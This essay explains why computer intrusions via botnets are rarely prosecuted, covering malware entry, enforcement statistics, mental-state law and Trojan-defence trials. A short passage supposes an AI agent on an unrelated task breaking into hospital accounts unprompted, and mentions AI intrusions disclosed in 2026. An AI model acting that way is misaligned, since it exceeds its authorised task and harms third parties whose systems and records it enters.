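# Why malware on unknowingly compromised computers is rarely prosecuted, and what that implies for enforcement against AI-driven intrusions

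## How a computer is taken over unnoticed, and who could be charged

Malware is software that acts on a computer against its owner's interests and without permission. Much of it serves to build botnets, which are groups of infected devices that someone other than their owners controls remotely. These devices include laptops, office servers, home routers, security cameras, video recorders and television boxes. A botnet can last for years without the owners noticing. Sality, which US and European authorities disrupted in late August 2026, had been infecting machines since 2003, and the owners were "typically unaware" of the infection, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

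Millions of computers are compromised without their owners' knowledge, and few of these infections lead to a criminal charge against anyone. This is partly because of how an infection works and partly because of what a court must find before it can convict. These reasons matter more now that AI systems have also broken into computers.

### How malware gets in

Attackers usually enter a router through a known flaw that nobody has repaired. A router, the box that connects a home or office to the internet, runs its own software, which the manufacturer stops updating after some years. The FBI warned in *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) that routers from 2010 or earlier probably no longer receive updates. TheMoon, one family of malware that exploits such routers, needs no password. It scans the internet for routers that accept outside connections and sends a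 command to a faulty script on them. Once installed, it contacts a server for instructions, which may be to scan for more vulnerable routers.

Newer equipment is also vulnerable. The malware AVrecon targets about 1,200 device models from seven manufacturers, according to the FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026). Patches exist for some of the flaws it uses, but many devices do not install them automatically, and patching an infected device may not remove the malware. Telekom Security's *From Infected Zyxel to Exposed C2* (2026) describes a customer's network device that was compromised even though it was running the latest software available for its model. Investigators found what were probably two unrelated intrusions on it, and the customer learned of the problem from the provider.

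Some devices are sold with malware already installed. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes in November 2026. Google concluded that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had deliberately installed the malware and sold access to criminals. An earlier botnet of the same type, BadBox 2.0, included over 10 million devices, according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). Other owners unwittingly install the malware themselves by downloading an app with hidden code that shares their home internet connection with strangers. Google (2026) described both routes when it acted against NetNut, a network of at least 2 million devices.

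### How orders arrive, and why the owner notices nothing

An infected machine is of little use to an attacker until it can receive commands. These usually come from a command-and-control server, which the botnet operator (the person who controls the infected machines) uses to direct them. A router infected with AVrecon exchanges the words "PING" and "PONG" with the server every 60 seconds until the server has a command to send, such as opening a tunnel for a stranger's traffic. Botnet operators rarely rely on a single server. *Zombie Botnets* (Maurushat, 2010) described botnets with several control points, some of which moved every week or every day, and machines that switched to a new control point when the old one stopped working. In a peer-to-peer botnet such as Sality, the infected machines pass commands directly to one another.

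The owner sees very little of this. Routers and cameras often cannot run antivirus software, according to the FBI, and most people never look at a router's settings after the first day. On some models, the attackers replace the router's built-in software with a version that starts AVrecon every time the device is switched on and silently disables updates, which makes the infection practically permanent. On others, restarting the device removes the malware, though in at least one case the control servers infected it again. The FBI lists overheating, connection problems and unfamiliar settings as warning signs, but most people would blame the first two on the router's age.

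Botnet operators also have good reason to stay hidden, since a machine that nobody suspects can keep earning money. Security executives made this point in Dark Reading's *When Bots Don't Care* (2008), which also cited a survey of nearly 2,250 consumers in which 71 percent had never heard of a botnet. Awareness may well have improved since then. Detection tools can miss botnets too. A researcher at the network company Lumen told CyberScoop that the control servers behind SocksEscort, the service that sold access to AVrecon-infected routers, escaped most of these tools for a very long time.

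When the owner eventually notices something, it is usually a side effect, such as websites treating the household's traffic as suspicious or the internet provider cutting off the connection. Whittaker (2026) warns in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* that the owner might even get a visit from the FBI.

### What botnets are used for

Botnet operators and their customers put the machines to a handful of main uses:

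- **Flooding a site with traffic.** Thousands of machines send requests at once until the target fails; four botnets with over three million infected devices between them produced attacks of about 30 terabits per second, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*.
- **Spam.** Infected machines send junk mail from many addresses, so that blocking any one of them achieves little.
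- **Password guessing.** The guesses are spread so thinly that they look like ordinary typing errors: in one network of about 8,000 hacked devices, mostly home and small-office routers, some 80 percent of cases involved a single attempt per account per day, as Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) reported.
- **Relaying other people's traffic.** The infected connection becomes a residential proxy, meaning a home or office line through which someone else's traffic runs so that it seems to start there; in one week of June 2026 Google saw 316 distinct clusters of attackers, criminals and spies among them, using what it suspected were NetNut connections.

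### The router and the hospital

An invented case, based on parts of real ones, shows who is involved. A family has an old router with a known flaw. Someone writes malware that exploits the flaw and sells it to a botnet operator, who infects the router and thousands of others and rents them out on a website. A customer pays for a month's access and uses the family's connection to try passwords on staff accounts at a hospital, one guess per account per day. One guess works, and the hospital's records show a login from the family's IP address.

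| Person | What they did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Machine owner (the family) | Bought a router, plugged it in, never updated it | Nothing of the infection or the hospital |
| Botnet operator | Infected the router and rented it out | That the router was someone else's; perhaps nothing about the hospital |
| Paying customer | Guessed the passwords and logged in | That the hospital had given no permission; perhaps not whose router it was |
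| Malware maker | Wrote and sold the malicious software | What it could do, though not necessarily where it would run |
| Device manufacturer | Sold a router with a flaw and later stopped updating it | Possibly that the flaw existed |
| Internet provider | Carried the traffic | Usually nothing, until somebody complained or looked |

The family is the victim of the router break-in but looks like the culprit in the hospital break-in.

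SocksEscort is a close real match. Since 2020 it had offered access to about 369,000 internet addresses, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware*. Customers hid behind these addresses while committing fraud, and the victims included a cryptocurrency holder in New York who lost $1 million and a Pennsylvania manufacturer that lost $700,000. Prices in this trade are low. Two similar services, Anyproxy and 5socks, charged $9.95 to $110 a month, according to the Justice Department's *Botnet Dismantled in International Operation, Russian and Kazakhstani Administrators Indicted*.

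One person or company can fill more than one of the six roles. If Google is right, Videostrong was both a manufacturer and the botnet operator. A role can also be split between people, which can make prosecution harder. The Justice Department's *Prosecuting the Sale of Botnets and Malicious Software* describes an older case in which undercover officers bought a botnet of thousands of computers. The seller could not be prosecuted in the US because there was no evidence that he had built it.

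### What makes a break-in a crime

Most hacking offences centre on unauthorised access, which means entering a computer, or part of one, without permission. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention requires its member states to outlaw accessing a computer system "intentionally" and "without right". The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), has a similar core offence of intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation (Congressional Research Service, 2021). A prosecutor must therefore prove an act, a lack of permission, and a mental element, which is what the defendant must have intended, known or disregarded.

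Permission is easy to settle in the router case, since nobody would argue that the family had invited the botnet operator in. It can be much harder elsewhere. The CFAA never explains what "without authorization" means, and courts have disagreed about its reach, as EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) complains. (EFF, a digital-rights group, has campaigned for years to narrow the law.)

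The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, gives the clearest definitions of the act and the mental element. It has no legal force until a legislature adopts it, and the CFAA has its own wording, but most US states use the Code's classification of mental states, according to The ALI Adviser. Under the Code, a person is guilty only if they acted voluntarily or failed to act when they had a legal duty to. The Code also sets out four levels of blame, which the example of a driver and a neighbour's gate can illustrate.

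- **Purpose**, or intent. The driver rams the gate because the driver wants it broken.
- **Knowledge.** The driver pulls a wide trailer through the gateway, practically certain that it will take the gate off. The driver would be happy for the gate to survive, but that makes no difference.
- **Recklessness.** The driver knows the brakes are failing and takes the hill above the gate anyway. This is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
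- **Negligence.** The brakes have squealed for months and the driver has never given it a thought. A reasonable person would have noticed the risk, and failing to do so was a gross lapse.

A reckless driver and a negligent one can break the same gate, but only the reckless driver was aware of the danger. Where a law names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence alone is not enough for a conviction. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it rules out the mental state that the offence requires, but not knowing the law is generally no defence. Someone who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise, so people can't protect themselves by refusing to look. That rule might apply to a customer who rents suspiciously cheap home connections and asks no questions.

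The family never accessed the hospital's computers and was at most careless about updates. That puts it on the lowest rung of this ladder, while the offence requires the highest. The botnet operator and the customer both acted on purpose, each in a different break-in. The malware maker and the manufacturer are harder to place because their position depends on what they knew about the use of their products.

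A criminal charge is one of several legal routes. The state brings it, must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison. In a civil suit, the injured party seeks money or an order to stop, and usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. Negligence is often enough for liability. The injured party can sue before it knows who the defendants are, as Google did when it sued the unidentified people behind BadBox 2.0 in a New York federal court. A regulator, meaning an agency that supervises a line of business, can demand changes or impose penalties, in many cases without proving that anyone meant harm. After the hospital break-in, prosecutors might charge the customer, the hospital might sue the manufacturer over the flaw, and a regulator might ask why a single correct guess was enough to get into a staff account.

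### Two meanings of "rarely prosecuted"

People who say that botnet infections are rarely prosecuted may mean that the machine owner faces no charge, or that nobody catches the attacker.

In the Anyproxy case, US prosecutors announced charges in May 2025 against four men who had allegedly earned more than $46 million by selling access to infected routers. The Justice Department described the routers' owners only as people whose devices had been infected without their knowledge. The Record noted that the department did not say where the four men were, and an indictment does not guarantee that they will stand trial. When the authorities took down SocksEscort in March 2026, the Justice Department announced the seizure of domains and servers but named no defendants. Some cases do lead to an arrest, as in May 2026, when Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building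 and running the Kimwolf botnet, according to Krebs on Security.

Owners like the family and botnet operators are both rarely prosecuted, but for nearly opposite reasons. Police can easily find the family, because the hospital's records lead to its internet connection, but the family lacks the mental element of the crime. The botnet operator has that mental element but is hard to find or lives where US police cannot make an arrest. Better tracing and more cooperation between countries would put more operators on trial, but would not lead to charges against more owners unless legislators also made it a crime to neglect a router.

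An AI company does not fit neatly on either side. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or login credentials. Its developer is the company that trains the model, and its deployer is the person or business that sets the agent to work. Suppose an agent working on an unrelated task had guessed at the hospital's passwords, and no person had told it to break in. The intrusions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026 make it worth asking who could be charged. The agent itself is an unlikely defendant, since the *Model Penal Code* defines an act as a bodily movement and counts only humans and, where relevant, corporations and associations as persons. The deployer may have known as little as the family did, but the family never gave its router a task. The developer made the tool, as the malware maker did, but for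 other purposes, and might have more in common with a manufacturer that sold a flawed product. Both would usually be much easier to find than a botnet operator, so the main difficulty would be the mental element, that is, how culpable each one's state of mind was.

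## How few intrusions lead to a charge

An intrusion leads to a trial only if someone notices and reports it, an agency decides to investigate, investigators name a suspect, and a prosecutor thinks the evidence will hold up. No official statistical series in the United States or the United Kingdom tracks infected machines through these stages. The closest substitute is data from England and Wales, where several bodies count offences under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the main British hacking law.

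### One year in England and Wales

The year to March 2025 is the most recent with figures for nearly every stage. The Office for National Statistics estimated the number of incidents from a household survey. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025) covers reports and police decisions, and Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025) reproduces the Solicitor General's answer with the court figure.

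| Stage | Number | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that victims noticed | about 692,000 | Office for National Statistics |
| Recorded offences | 55,576 | Action Fraud, then the national reporting service |
| Offences referred to a police force | 2,202 | National Fraud Intelligence Bureau |
| Cases closed with no suspect | 3,190 | Police forces |
| Cases closed with a charge or summons | 61 | Police forces |
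| Offences reaching a first court hearing | 197 | Crown Prosecution Service |

The rows aren't exactly comparable. The survey leaves out businesses, which can also report offences. Some cases police close are from earlier years, which is why they could close 3,190 without a suspect after receiving only 2,202. The court figure counts offences, and one defendant may face several. As a rough comparison, there was about one charge for every 900 recorded offences (0.11 percent) and one for every 11,000 incidents in the survey.

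Even the 692,000 figure covers only what people noticed. In 56 percent of the survey's virus incidents, the device worked badly or stopped working, and in 30 percent, pop-ups kept appearing. A router that relays a stranger's traffic may show neither sign, so the family whose router was used in the hospital break-in would probably have told the interviewer that nothing had happened.

Reported cases are most often dropped before any detective sees them. The National Fraud Intelligence Bureau screened out reports with no viable line of enquiry, and only about 4 percent of recorded offences went to a police force.

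Failure to find a suspect explains less of the gap with other crimes than one might expect, because thieves usually get away too. Police closed 70.8 percent of that year's thefts without identifying anyone, against 68 percent of the computer misuse cases they closed. Yet 7.3 percent of thefts led to a charge, and only 1.3 percent of the closed computer misuse cases did. (The theft figures are shares of recorded offences, so the comparison is rough.)

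Identifying a suspect often isn't enough either. Police closed 587 computer misuse cases because of evidential difficulties even though they had identified a suspect and the victim supported action. That is nearly ten such cases for every charge. The statistics don't show what evidence was missing, but it might have been proof of who was at the keyboard or proof of intent. If an AI company disclosed a break-in by its own model, the case would skip the stages at which most cases end, but it could still fail for lack of evidence.

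Hacking cases that reach court usually end in conviction. In Britain, nearly 90 percent did in 2018, according to The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019), which put the chance of prison at 16 percent. Prosecutors presumably bring the cases they expect to win.

Charges were rare in earlier years too. The law firm RPC counted 65 prosecutions in 2018 against 17,900 reported cases, or 0.36 percent (City AM, *Less than one per cent of cyber crimes lead to prosecution*). In 2019 it counted 57 prosecutions against 17,600 reported cases (Infosecurity Magazine).

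I would not rely on the drop from 0.36 to 0.11 percent as evidence that enforcement collapsed.

One figure counts prosecutions and the other counts police charges. The Home Office's rate was still 0.36 percent a year earlier, when police recorded 147 charges. Recorded offences then rose by 36 percent, mainly because more people reported hacked email and social media accounts. The Metropolitan Police also had trouble submitting its data. Its closed cases fell from 2,851 to 897, which accounts for almost three quarters of the national fall.

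Reports have continued to rise. The Office for National Statistics gives figures of 62,241 recorded computer misuse offences and 817,000 survey incidents for the year to June 2026, although some of the rise in recorded offences is due to a new reporting service, Report Fraud. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026), published in July, omits its usual computer misuse chapter because the police were still moving to the new system.

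### The American estimate of 0.3 percent

In 2018 the think tank Third Way estimated that about 0.3 percent of reported cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest. Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, in *To Catch a Hacker*, had no national count of such arrests to work from, so they assembled one for 2016. State and local police had reported 581 arrests for hacking, and the Secret Service 251 for cybercrime. The FBI had published no comparable figure for that year, so they assumed that it made about as many arrests as in 2014 (105) or 2015 (49). They put the total at 871 to 927. (The parts they list add up to ten more, which makes no real difference.)

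They then divided that number by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received in 2016, which gave a rate of 0.31 percent. If only one victim in six goes to the police, the true number of incidents would be six times higher and the rate about 0.05 percent.

Eoyang and colleagues acknowledged that their data were poor. One weakness is that most of the arrests were for hacking, while the complaints covered every kind of internet crime. Their comparison with the 18 percent of property crimes and 46 percent of violent crimes that police cleared in 2016 also has a weakness, because a clearance rate counts solved cases and Third Way counted people arrested. Arresting one burglar can clear twenty burglaries, but a hacker behind twenty complaints would appear only once in Third Way's count. However, a clearance also requires a charge and a referral for prosecution,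 which an arrest does not.

The estimate is now out of date. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, more than three times the 2016 number, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

Many of the million complaints to IC3 have little to do with break-ins. About 453,000 concerned fraud, which accounted for 85 percent of the losses. IC3 lists $8.6 billion lost to investment schemes and $435 million to data breaches. Some frauds begin with a hacked account, so the categories overlap, but dividing hacking arrests by a million complaints would still mostly measure how common scams are. The total also includes only what victims choose to report, as CyberScoop noted.

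The US Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) counted people sentenced in federal courts in the fiscal years 2014 to 2021 who had used hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web in their crimes. A search of indictments, plea agreements and presentence reports found 2,590 of them. Only 525 had used hacking, between 55 and 81 a year, with no clear trend. That figure overstates the number of intruders because it counts phishing (tricking people into giving up their details) as hacking, but it also leaves out state courts and anyone who benefited from a hack that somebody else carried out.

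### How the rate moves with the denominator

Dividing 927 arrests, the upper end of Third Way's range, by different totals can give very different rates. The first four rows below use Third Way's figures for 2016. The last uses the size of the later BadBox 2.0 botnet, only to show scale.

| What the arrests are divided by | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints of malware or ransomware | 5,456 | 17% |
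| Complaints that might involve a breach or an attempt | 193,700 | 0.48% |
| All complaints | 298,728 | 0.31% |
| Estimated incidents, if one in six is reported | about 1.8 million | 0.05% |
| Infected machines in one very large botnet | 10 million | 0.009% |

The smallest denominator gives a rate of 17 percent, which makes hacking look about as well policed as property crime. That rate is far too high, since many of those arrests probably had nothing to do with malware. The largest denominator, the number of infected machines, gives a rate close to zero, but this is misleading too because one person can infect many machines. If the police charge someone who runs a botnet of a million routers, the rate is one charge per million infections, even though the person responsible for all of them has been charged. Real attacks can approach this scale. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in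 150 countries in 2017.

Official records can't settle which rate is fairest. Until 2021 the main US police statistics had no code for cybercrime among the offences known to police, according to the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025). Police could log such a case as fraud or under "all other offenses", but only if they had made an arrest, so the statistics can't show how many cases ended without one.

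The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies collect cybercrime data in different ways and share no official definition of cybercrime (HSToday, *Cybercrime Reporting Mechanisms Vary, and Agencies Face Challenges in Developing Metrics*). In 2022, Congress told the Justice Department to develop categories of cybercrime. The National Academies have since proposed a national clearinghouse for the data, in a study the FBI paid for.

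British court data have a similar gap. According to Parallel Parliament, the Ministry of Justice told Parliament that its database does not separate malware, ransomware and phishing cases, and that searching the records by hand would cost too much.

### Why institutions let most cases go

Only about one computer misuse offence in 14 reaches the police or Action Fraud, according to crime survey figures cited by Turner. The Cyber Helpline, a British charity that supports victims, puts the reporting rate at 36 percent, compared with 79 percent for offline crime (SecureWorld, 2024). Its figure may be higher because it also covers online harms such as stalking. The lower figure seems the better guide for ordinary malware, because only 10 percent of virus incidents in the 2025 survey cost the victim any money, and people who have lost nothing have little reason to report it.

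The police also have too few specialists for the reports they do get. Fraud and computer misuse offences in England and Wales rose by 88 percent over five years, while staff in cyber and economic crime roles grew by 31 percent, according to a Forbes Solicitors analysis in IT Brief UK's *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (2026). That left an average of 448 offences per full-time employee.

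Eoyang and colleagues collected older American figures that support the same conclusion. The Manhattan district attorney's office had 15 forensic specialists for 550 prosecutors and more than 100,000 cases a year. Only 79 of the country's 409 publicly funded crime laboratories offered dedicated digital evidence support, and some officers received just 12 hours of digital evidence training a year. A local detective who takes a complaint about a hacked router may therefore have nobody to refer it to.

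Small losses hinder prosecution more in practice than in law. Under the CFAA, damaging a computer can become a more serious offence if, within a year, losses reach $5,000 or the damage affects ten or more computers. Almost any botnet would meet the second condition. But the losses are reported in thousands of separate complaints, most of them too small to justify an investigation, and nobody may realise that they are connected. A hospital that loses its records is far more likely to get a detective's attention than the owners of the routers that the attacker used.

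With limited staff, agencies concentrate on big cases. RPC told City AM that British police had understandably given priority to attacks with a possible "nation state impact" and left much of the rest to the private sector. It attributed the low number of prosecutions to a shortage of police resources and the difficulty of pursuing attackers abroad. Concentrating on big cases is a sensible way to protect the most machines, because one successful case against a major botnet operator may do more good than a hundred against people who guessed an acquaintance's password. But it keeps the number of charges low even when police choose their targets well.

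## Why the unaware owner of an infected computer is rarely charged or sued

The family whose router was used in the hospital break-in would be easy to find, but a prosecutor would have almost nothing to charge them with, and a civil claim by the hospital would probably fail too.

### The criminal case, element by element

British law is a good test because its basic hacking offence is so broad. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, a person commits the offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Wilson (2019), in *Computer (Mis)use and the Law*, points out that the offence does not require anyone to gain access, and argues that it covers too much. The customer in the hospital case would have committed it with the first wrong guess.

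Even so, the offence does not apply to the family. They do cause a computer to perform a function whenever they switch on the router, but they do it to get online, which they are allowed to do. They did not intend to enter the hospital's system and did not know that anyone else was trying to. Failing to update the router would count only if they had a legal duty to update it, and neither the British Act nor the CFAA imposes one.

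Both countries have hacking offences that cover reckless damage, but the prosecution must still prove a deliberate intrusion or an act that the defendant knew was unauthorised. Someone who ignores updates for years is arguably taking a risk with other people's computers, but that recklessness alone does not meet this requirement.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Why it fails against the family |
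|---|---|---|
| UK, section 1 | Causing a computer to perform a function, intending access known to be unauthorised | No such intent or knowledge |
| UK, section 3 | An act known to be unauthorised, with intent to impair a computer or recklessness about impairing it | No act they knew to be unauthorised |
| UK, section 3ZA | An act known to be unauthorised that causes or risks serious damage, with intent or recklessness about the damage | The same, however bad the damage |
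| US, CFAA access offence | Intentional access without authorisation that obtains information | No intentional access |
| US, CFAA reckless damage offence | Intentional access without authorisation that recklessly causes damage | No intentional access |

Section 3ZA covers disruption to health services and carries up to 14 years in prison, or life in the most serious cases. A disaster at the hospital would therefore expose the customer to a much longer sentence, but it would not make the family guilty of a crime.

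### After a warning

Suppose the internet provider now writes to tell the family that their router is infected. If they read the letter and do nothing, they can no longer claim ignorance. They are knowingly leaving a stranger with the means to attack other people, which looks a lot like recklessness.

The family's conduct is still a poor fit for the hacking offences. They may know that the router is infected without knowing about the hospital, and knowing either is not the same as intending to break in. They are also authorised to use their own router. A prosecutor might point out that section 3 treats causing an act to be done as doing it, but would then have to show that the family caused what the botnet operator and the customer freely chose to do. The case would be much easier if the family had kept the router running in return for a share of the proceeds. Someone who deploys an AI agent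 that a stranger then hijacks is in a similar position, at least until somebody tells them.

Throwing the letter away unread would not necessarily protect the family, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The leading American case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute in which a company called Pentalpha copied SEB's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without mentioning the copying. Under the Supreme Court's test, reproduced by FindLaw, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. This test is stricter than recklessness or negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the Court had never before held that wilful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling could extend to every federal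 crime that requires knowledge.

Leaving a letter unopened would rarely meet that test. Many people would take the letter for junk mail or a scam, and not unreasonably, since the Reveton ransomware displayed fake FBI notices demanding a fine. An owner who suspected the infection and told the provider to stop writing would come closer. Even then, wilful blindness would only substitute for knowledge, and the prosecution would still have to prove an intentional intrusion.

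It is hard to say whether any owner has ever been charged for ignoring a warning. Steel (2014), in *Technical Soddi Defenses*, reviewed ten years of American cases in which defendants blamed malware or a stranger, and none of those he describes was a prosecution for leaving an infection in place. But Steel was studying that defence, so his search could easily have missed such a case.

Legislators could make it an offence to neglect a computer. In *Cyber Negligence*, Moskowitz (2012) considered where such an offence might begin. He compared his grandmother, who never updates her computer, with three people arrested in Spain for allegedly running a program that let their machines join an attack on a website. He also compared computer owners to a gun owner whose weapon is used in a crime. The gun owner might have locked it in a safe, left it on the kitchen counter or in the driveway, or put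 up a flier advertising that it was there. Moskowitz thought the law should tolerate some laziness but set a limit, partly because a skilled attacker can claim to be as ignorant as the grandmother. A duty that began with a clear warning would be fairer than a general duty to keep up with updates, because the warning would at least tell the owner what to do.

### Defendants who blamed malware

Ignorance protects an owner only if the court believes the owner was unaware. In 2003 three British defendants avoided conviction after blaming Trojans, which are malicious programs disguised as harmless ones. *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* (Brenner, Carrier and Henninger, 2005) describes this defense as a new version of an old argument that American lawyers call SODDI, for "some other dude did it".

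The best known of the three is Aaron Caffrey, a 19-year-old from Dorset. In September 2001 an attack from his home computer had severely slowed the Port of Houston's web systems. Prosecutors said that Caffrey, whose girlfriend was American, was targeting a chatroom user who had insulted Americans, and that the port's server was only one of the machines the attack passed through. Both sides agreed that the attack came from his computer (The Register, 2003), but Caffrey said that other hackers had taken control of it and planted the evidence.

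Neil Barrett, an expert witness for the prosecution, found the attack script on Caffrey's computer, along with a record of its being run and chat logs in which Caffrey apparently discussed the attack. Barrett found no Trojan and no sign that anyone had controlled the machine remotely or used a secure deletion tool. Caffrey told the jury that a Trojan could have erased itself and that the police could not have tested every file. The jury took about three hours to clear him of the single charge, unauthorised modification of computer material. *Teenage hacker cleared of crashing Houston's computer system* (Arthur, 2003) also reported the acquittal. A journalist who sat through much of the trial thought the jurors had been unable to follow the technical evidence.

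The two other cases both concerned indecent images of children, and both ended without a verdict on the evidence. An expert found a Trojan on Karl Schofield's computer and concluded that it had put the images there. Prosecutors accepted this and dropped the charges. Julian Green faced 13 charges over 172 images. A defence expert found 11 Trojans on his computer, set to visit "inappropriate sites" whenever he opened his browser. The prosecution disputed the expert's conclusions but offered no evidence, because it couldn't show that Green had downloaded the images and it had other doubts about the computer's history.

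These cases worried prosecutors because they seemed to require proving a negative. Once a defendant raises the possibility of malware, the prosecution has to rule it out beyond reasonable doubt. Blaming an unknown stranger usually sounds desperate in an ordinary trial, but it can sound plausible in a computer case because jurors know that anonymous hackers exist and have little experience to test the story against. Barrett feared that Caffrey's acquittal had given careless hackers and paedophiles a "get out of jail free" card.

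That fear turned out to be exaggerated, at least in the United States. Steel found no published American case from 2004 to 2014 in which this defence, or the related claim that a stranger had used the defendant's Wi-Fi, led to an acquittal. In one case a trial judge acquitted a man who blamed his roommate, but an appeal court restored the jury's conviction. Steel may have missed some successes, because not all cases are published and an acquittal by a jury often leaves no written judgment. Prosecutors may also have stopped bringing their weaker cases.

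### How investigators test the claim

Finding malware on a computer does not show that the malware was responsible for the crime. Steel criticises defence experts who reasoned that because malware was present, and malware can in theory download illegal images, it must have done so. A better test is to run the program under observation, or analyse its code, to see whether it can do what the defendant says it did. The malware must also have been on the computer at the time of the alleged offences. In the case of Matthew Bandy, an Arizona teenager, a second examination found that it had arrived after them.

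Brenner and colleagues compare examining the computer to examining a house from which someone has fired a shot. An investigator checks the ways in, such as passwords, network connections and programs that accept outside commands, and looks at which programs start automatically. Provider logs may show whether traffic went to the malware. If the investigator finds no malware, they look for signs that somebody removed it. Most deleted files remain on the disk until something overwrites them, and a wiping tool can leave gaps, such as a single blank entry in an otherwise full table. Signs of wiping prove little, though, because people also use these tools to protect their privacy or to destroy evidence of their own crimes.

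*R v F (2025)* (Ali, 2025) is a rare account of the whole process by an expert witness. The defendant, charged with making indecent images of children, said someone had hacked his phones. Ali first checked whether the claim was plausible on paper. The defence relied on a phone bill that showed data use while the defendant was apparently in custody, but this was ordinary background traffic. Breaking into two up-to-date phones with different operating systems would also have required secret flaws worth millions of dollars.

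Ali then searched copies of the phones' contents for known traces of spyware. The only matches came from websites the defendant had visited about security and monitoring tools. Ali also found that the images came from a group the defendant had asked to join on the messaging app Telegram, which automatically saved most of what the members posted. A police detective agreed with all these findings. At the trial the defendant accepted that nobody had hacked him and blamed his friends instead.

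The jury then asked how sure it had to be that the defendant had meant to download the material. The judge said it could convict on a count only if it was sure he had intentionally downloaded at least one image in that count's category. The jury convicted him on every count. Material the app had saved automatically would not have been enough to convict him, and the same principle protects a family whose router relays traffic on its own.

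Some modern malware is much harder to rule out than malware was in Caffrey's day. *Trojan Defense Revisited* (2020) argues that examining a computer's storage can no longer refute the defence when the malware is sophisticated. Some malware runs only in memory and disappears when the power goes off, which could hurt an innocent owner as much as a prosecutor. On some router models a restart removes AVrecon, so officers who unplugged the family's router to take it away might destroy the best evidence in the family's favour.

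### The danger of charging the wrong person

Rasch (2004), a former head of the Justice Department's computer crime unit, worried as much about convicting the innocent as about acquitting the guilty. In *The Giant Wooden Horse Did It*, he warned that someone with modest skills could plant evidence on another person's computer and leave almost no trace. The Doomjuice worm did something similar in 2004 when it copied the source code of an earlier virus, MyDoom, onto its victims' computers, possibly so that MyDoom's author would not be the only person who had it.

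Julie Amero, a substitute teacher in Connecticut, nearly went to prison because of adware. Pornographic pop-ups appeared on a classroom computer in front of her pupils, and a jury convicted her on four counts of endangering a child. The court did not let her lawyers argue that malware was responsible. Independent experts later found adware on the machine and found that nobody had made a proper forensic copy of the drive. A court threw out the conviction in 2007, but Amero later pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct.

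Michael Fiola, a Massachusetts state employee, lost his job after his employer's technicians reported illegal images on his work laptop. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2008, but he did not get his job back. Steel thought the defence report's claims went far beyond its evidence, so it remains unclear how the images got there.

Police software can also be wrong. In a later case that Ali describes, *R v M* (2026), a forensic tool identified the defendant as the creator of several WhatsApp groups. He had pleaded guilty to other offences but denied creating the groups, and suspected that someone else had used his devices. His suspicion was wrong, but he had created none of the groups. The tool had probably misread the data.

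Steel found that people like the family, whose connections or computers a stranger had used, "rarely end up in court" because investigators usually clear up the confusion before charging anyone, though sometimes only after a search. In Evansville in 2012, a SWAT team raided a woman's home over threats that someone had posted through her internet connection. The police later arrested a neighbour who had been using her unsecured Wi-Fi. A detective had noticed the open network before the raid, but the department did not properly consider it.

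### The BBC's botnet

In March 2009 the BBC technology programme *Click* took control of almost 22,000 of other people's infected computers. It had bought the botnet from Russian and Ukrainian hackers through a chatroom. The programme's makers used it to send more than 10,000 junk emails to their own test accounts. Then, with the consent of the security company Prevx, they flooded one of its backup sites with traffic and brought it down with only 60 machines. Afterwards they warned the computers' owners and gave up the botnet.

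The BBC said its botnet experiment would have been illegal only if it had acted with criminal intent. Struan Robertson, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, disagreed in Out-Law's *BBC programme broke law with botnets, says lawyer* (2009). Section 1 applies when someone means to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised, and a good motive is no defence. Prevx had agreed to the attack on its site, but the owners of the 60 computers had not agreed to take part, as Dark Reading's *BBC Botnet Experiment IS Illegal, No Matter What They Say* pointed out.

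Opinion was more divided on section 3, the more serious offence. The security firm Sophos thought the BBC had committed it, while Robertson saw neither the intent nor the recklessness it requires. The current wording gives Sophos some support, because it covers a knowingly unauthorised act done with intent to impair "any computer", and the programme's makers used other people's machines without permission to make a site unreachable. Prevx had volunteered, but that may not matter because the unauthorised act was the use of the 60 machines.

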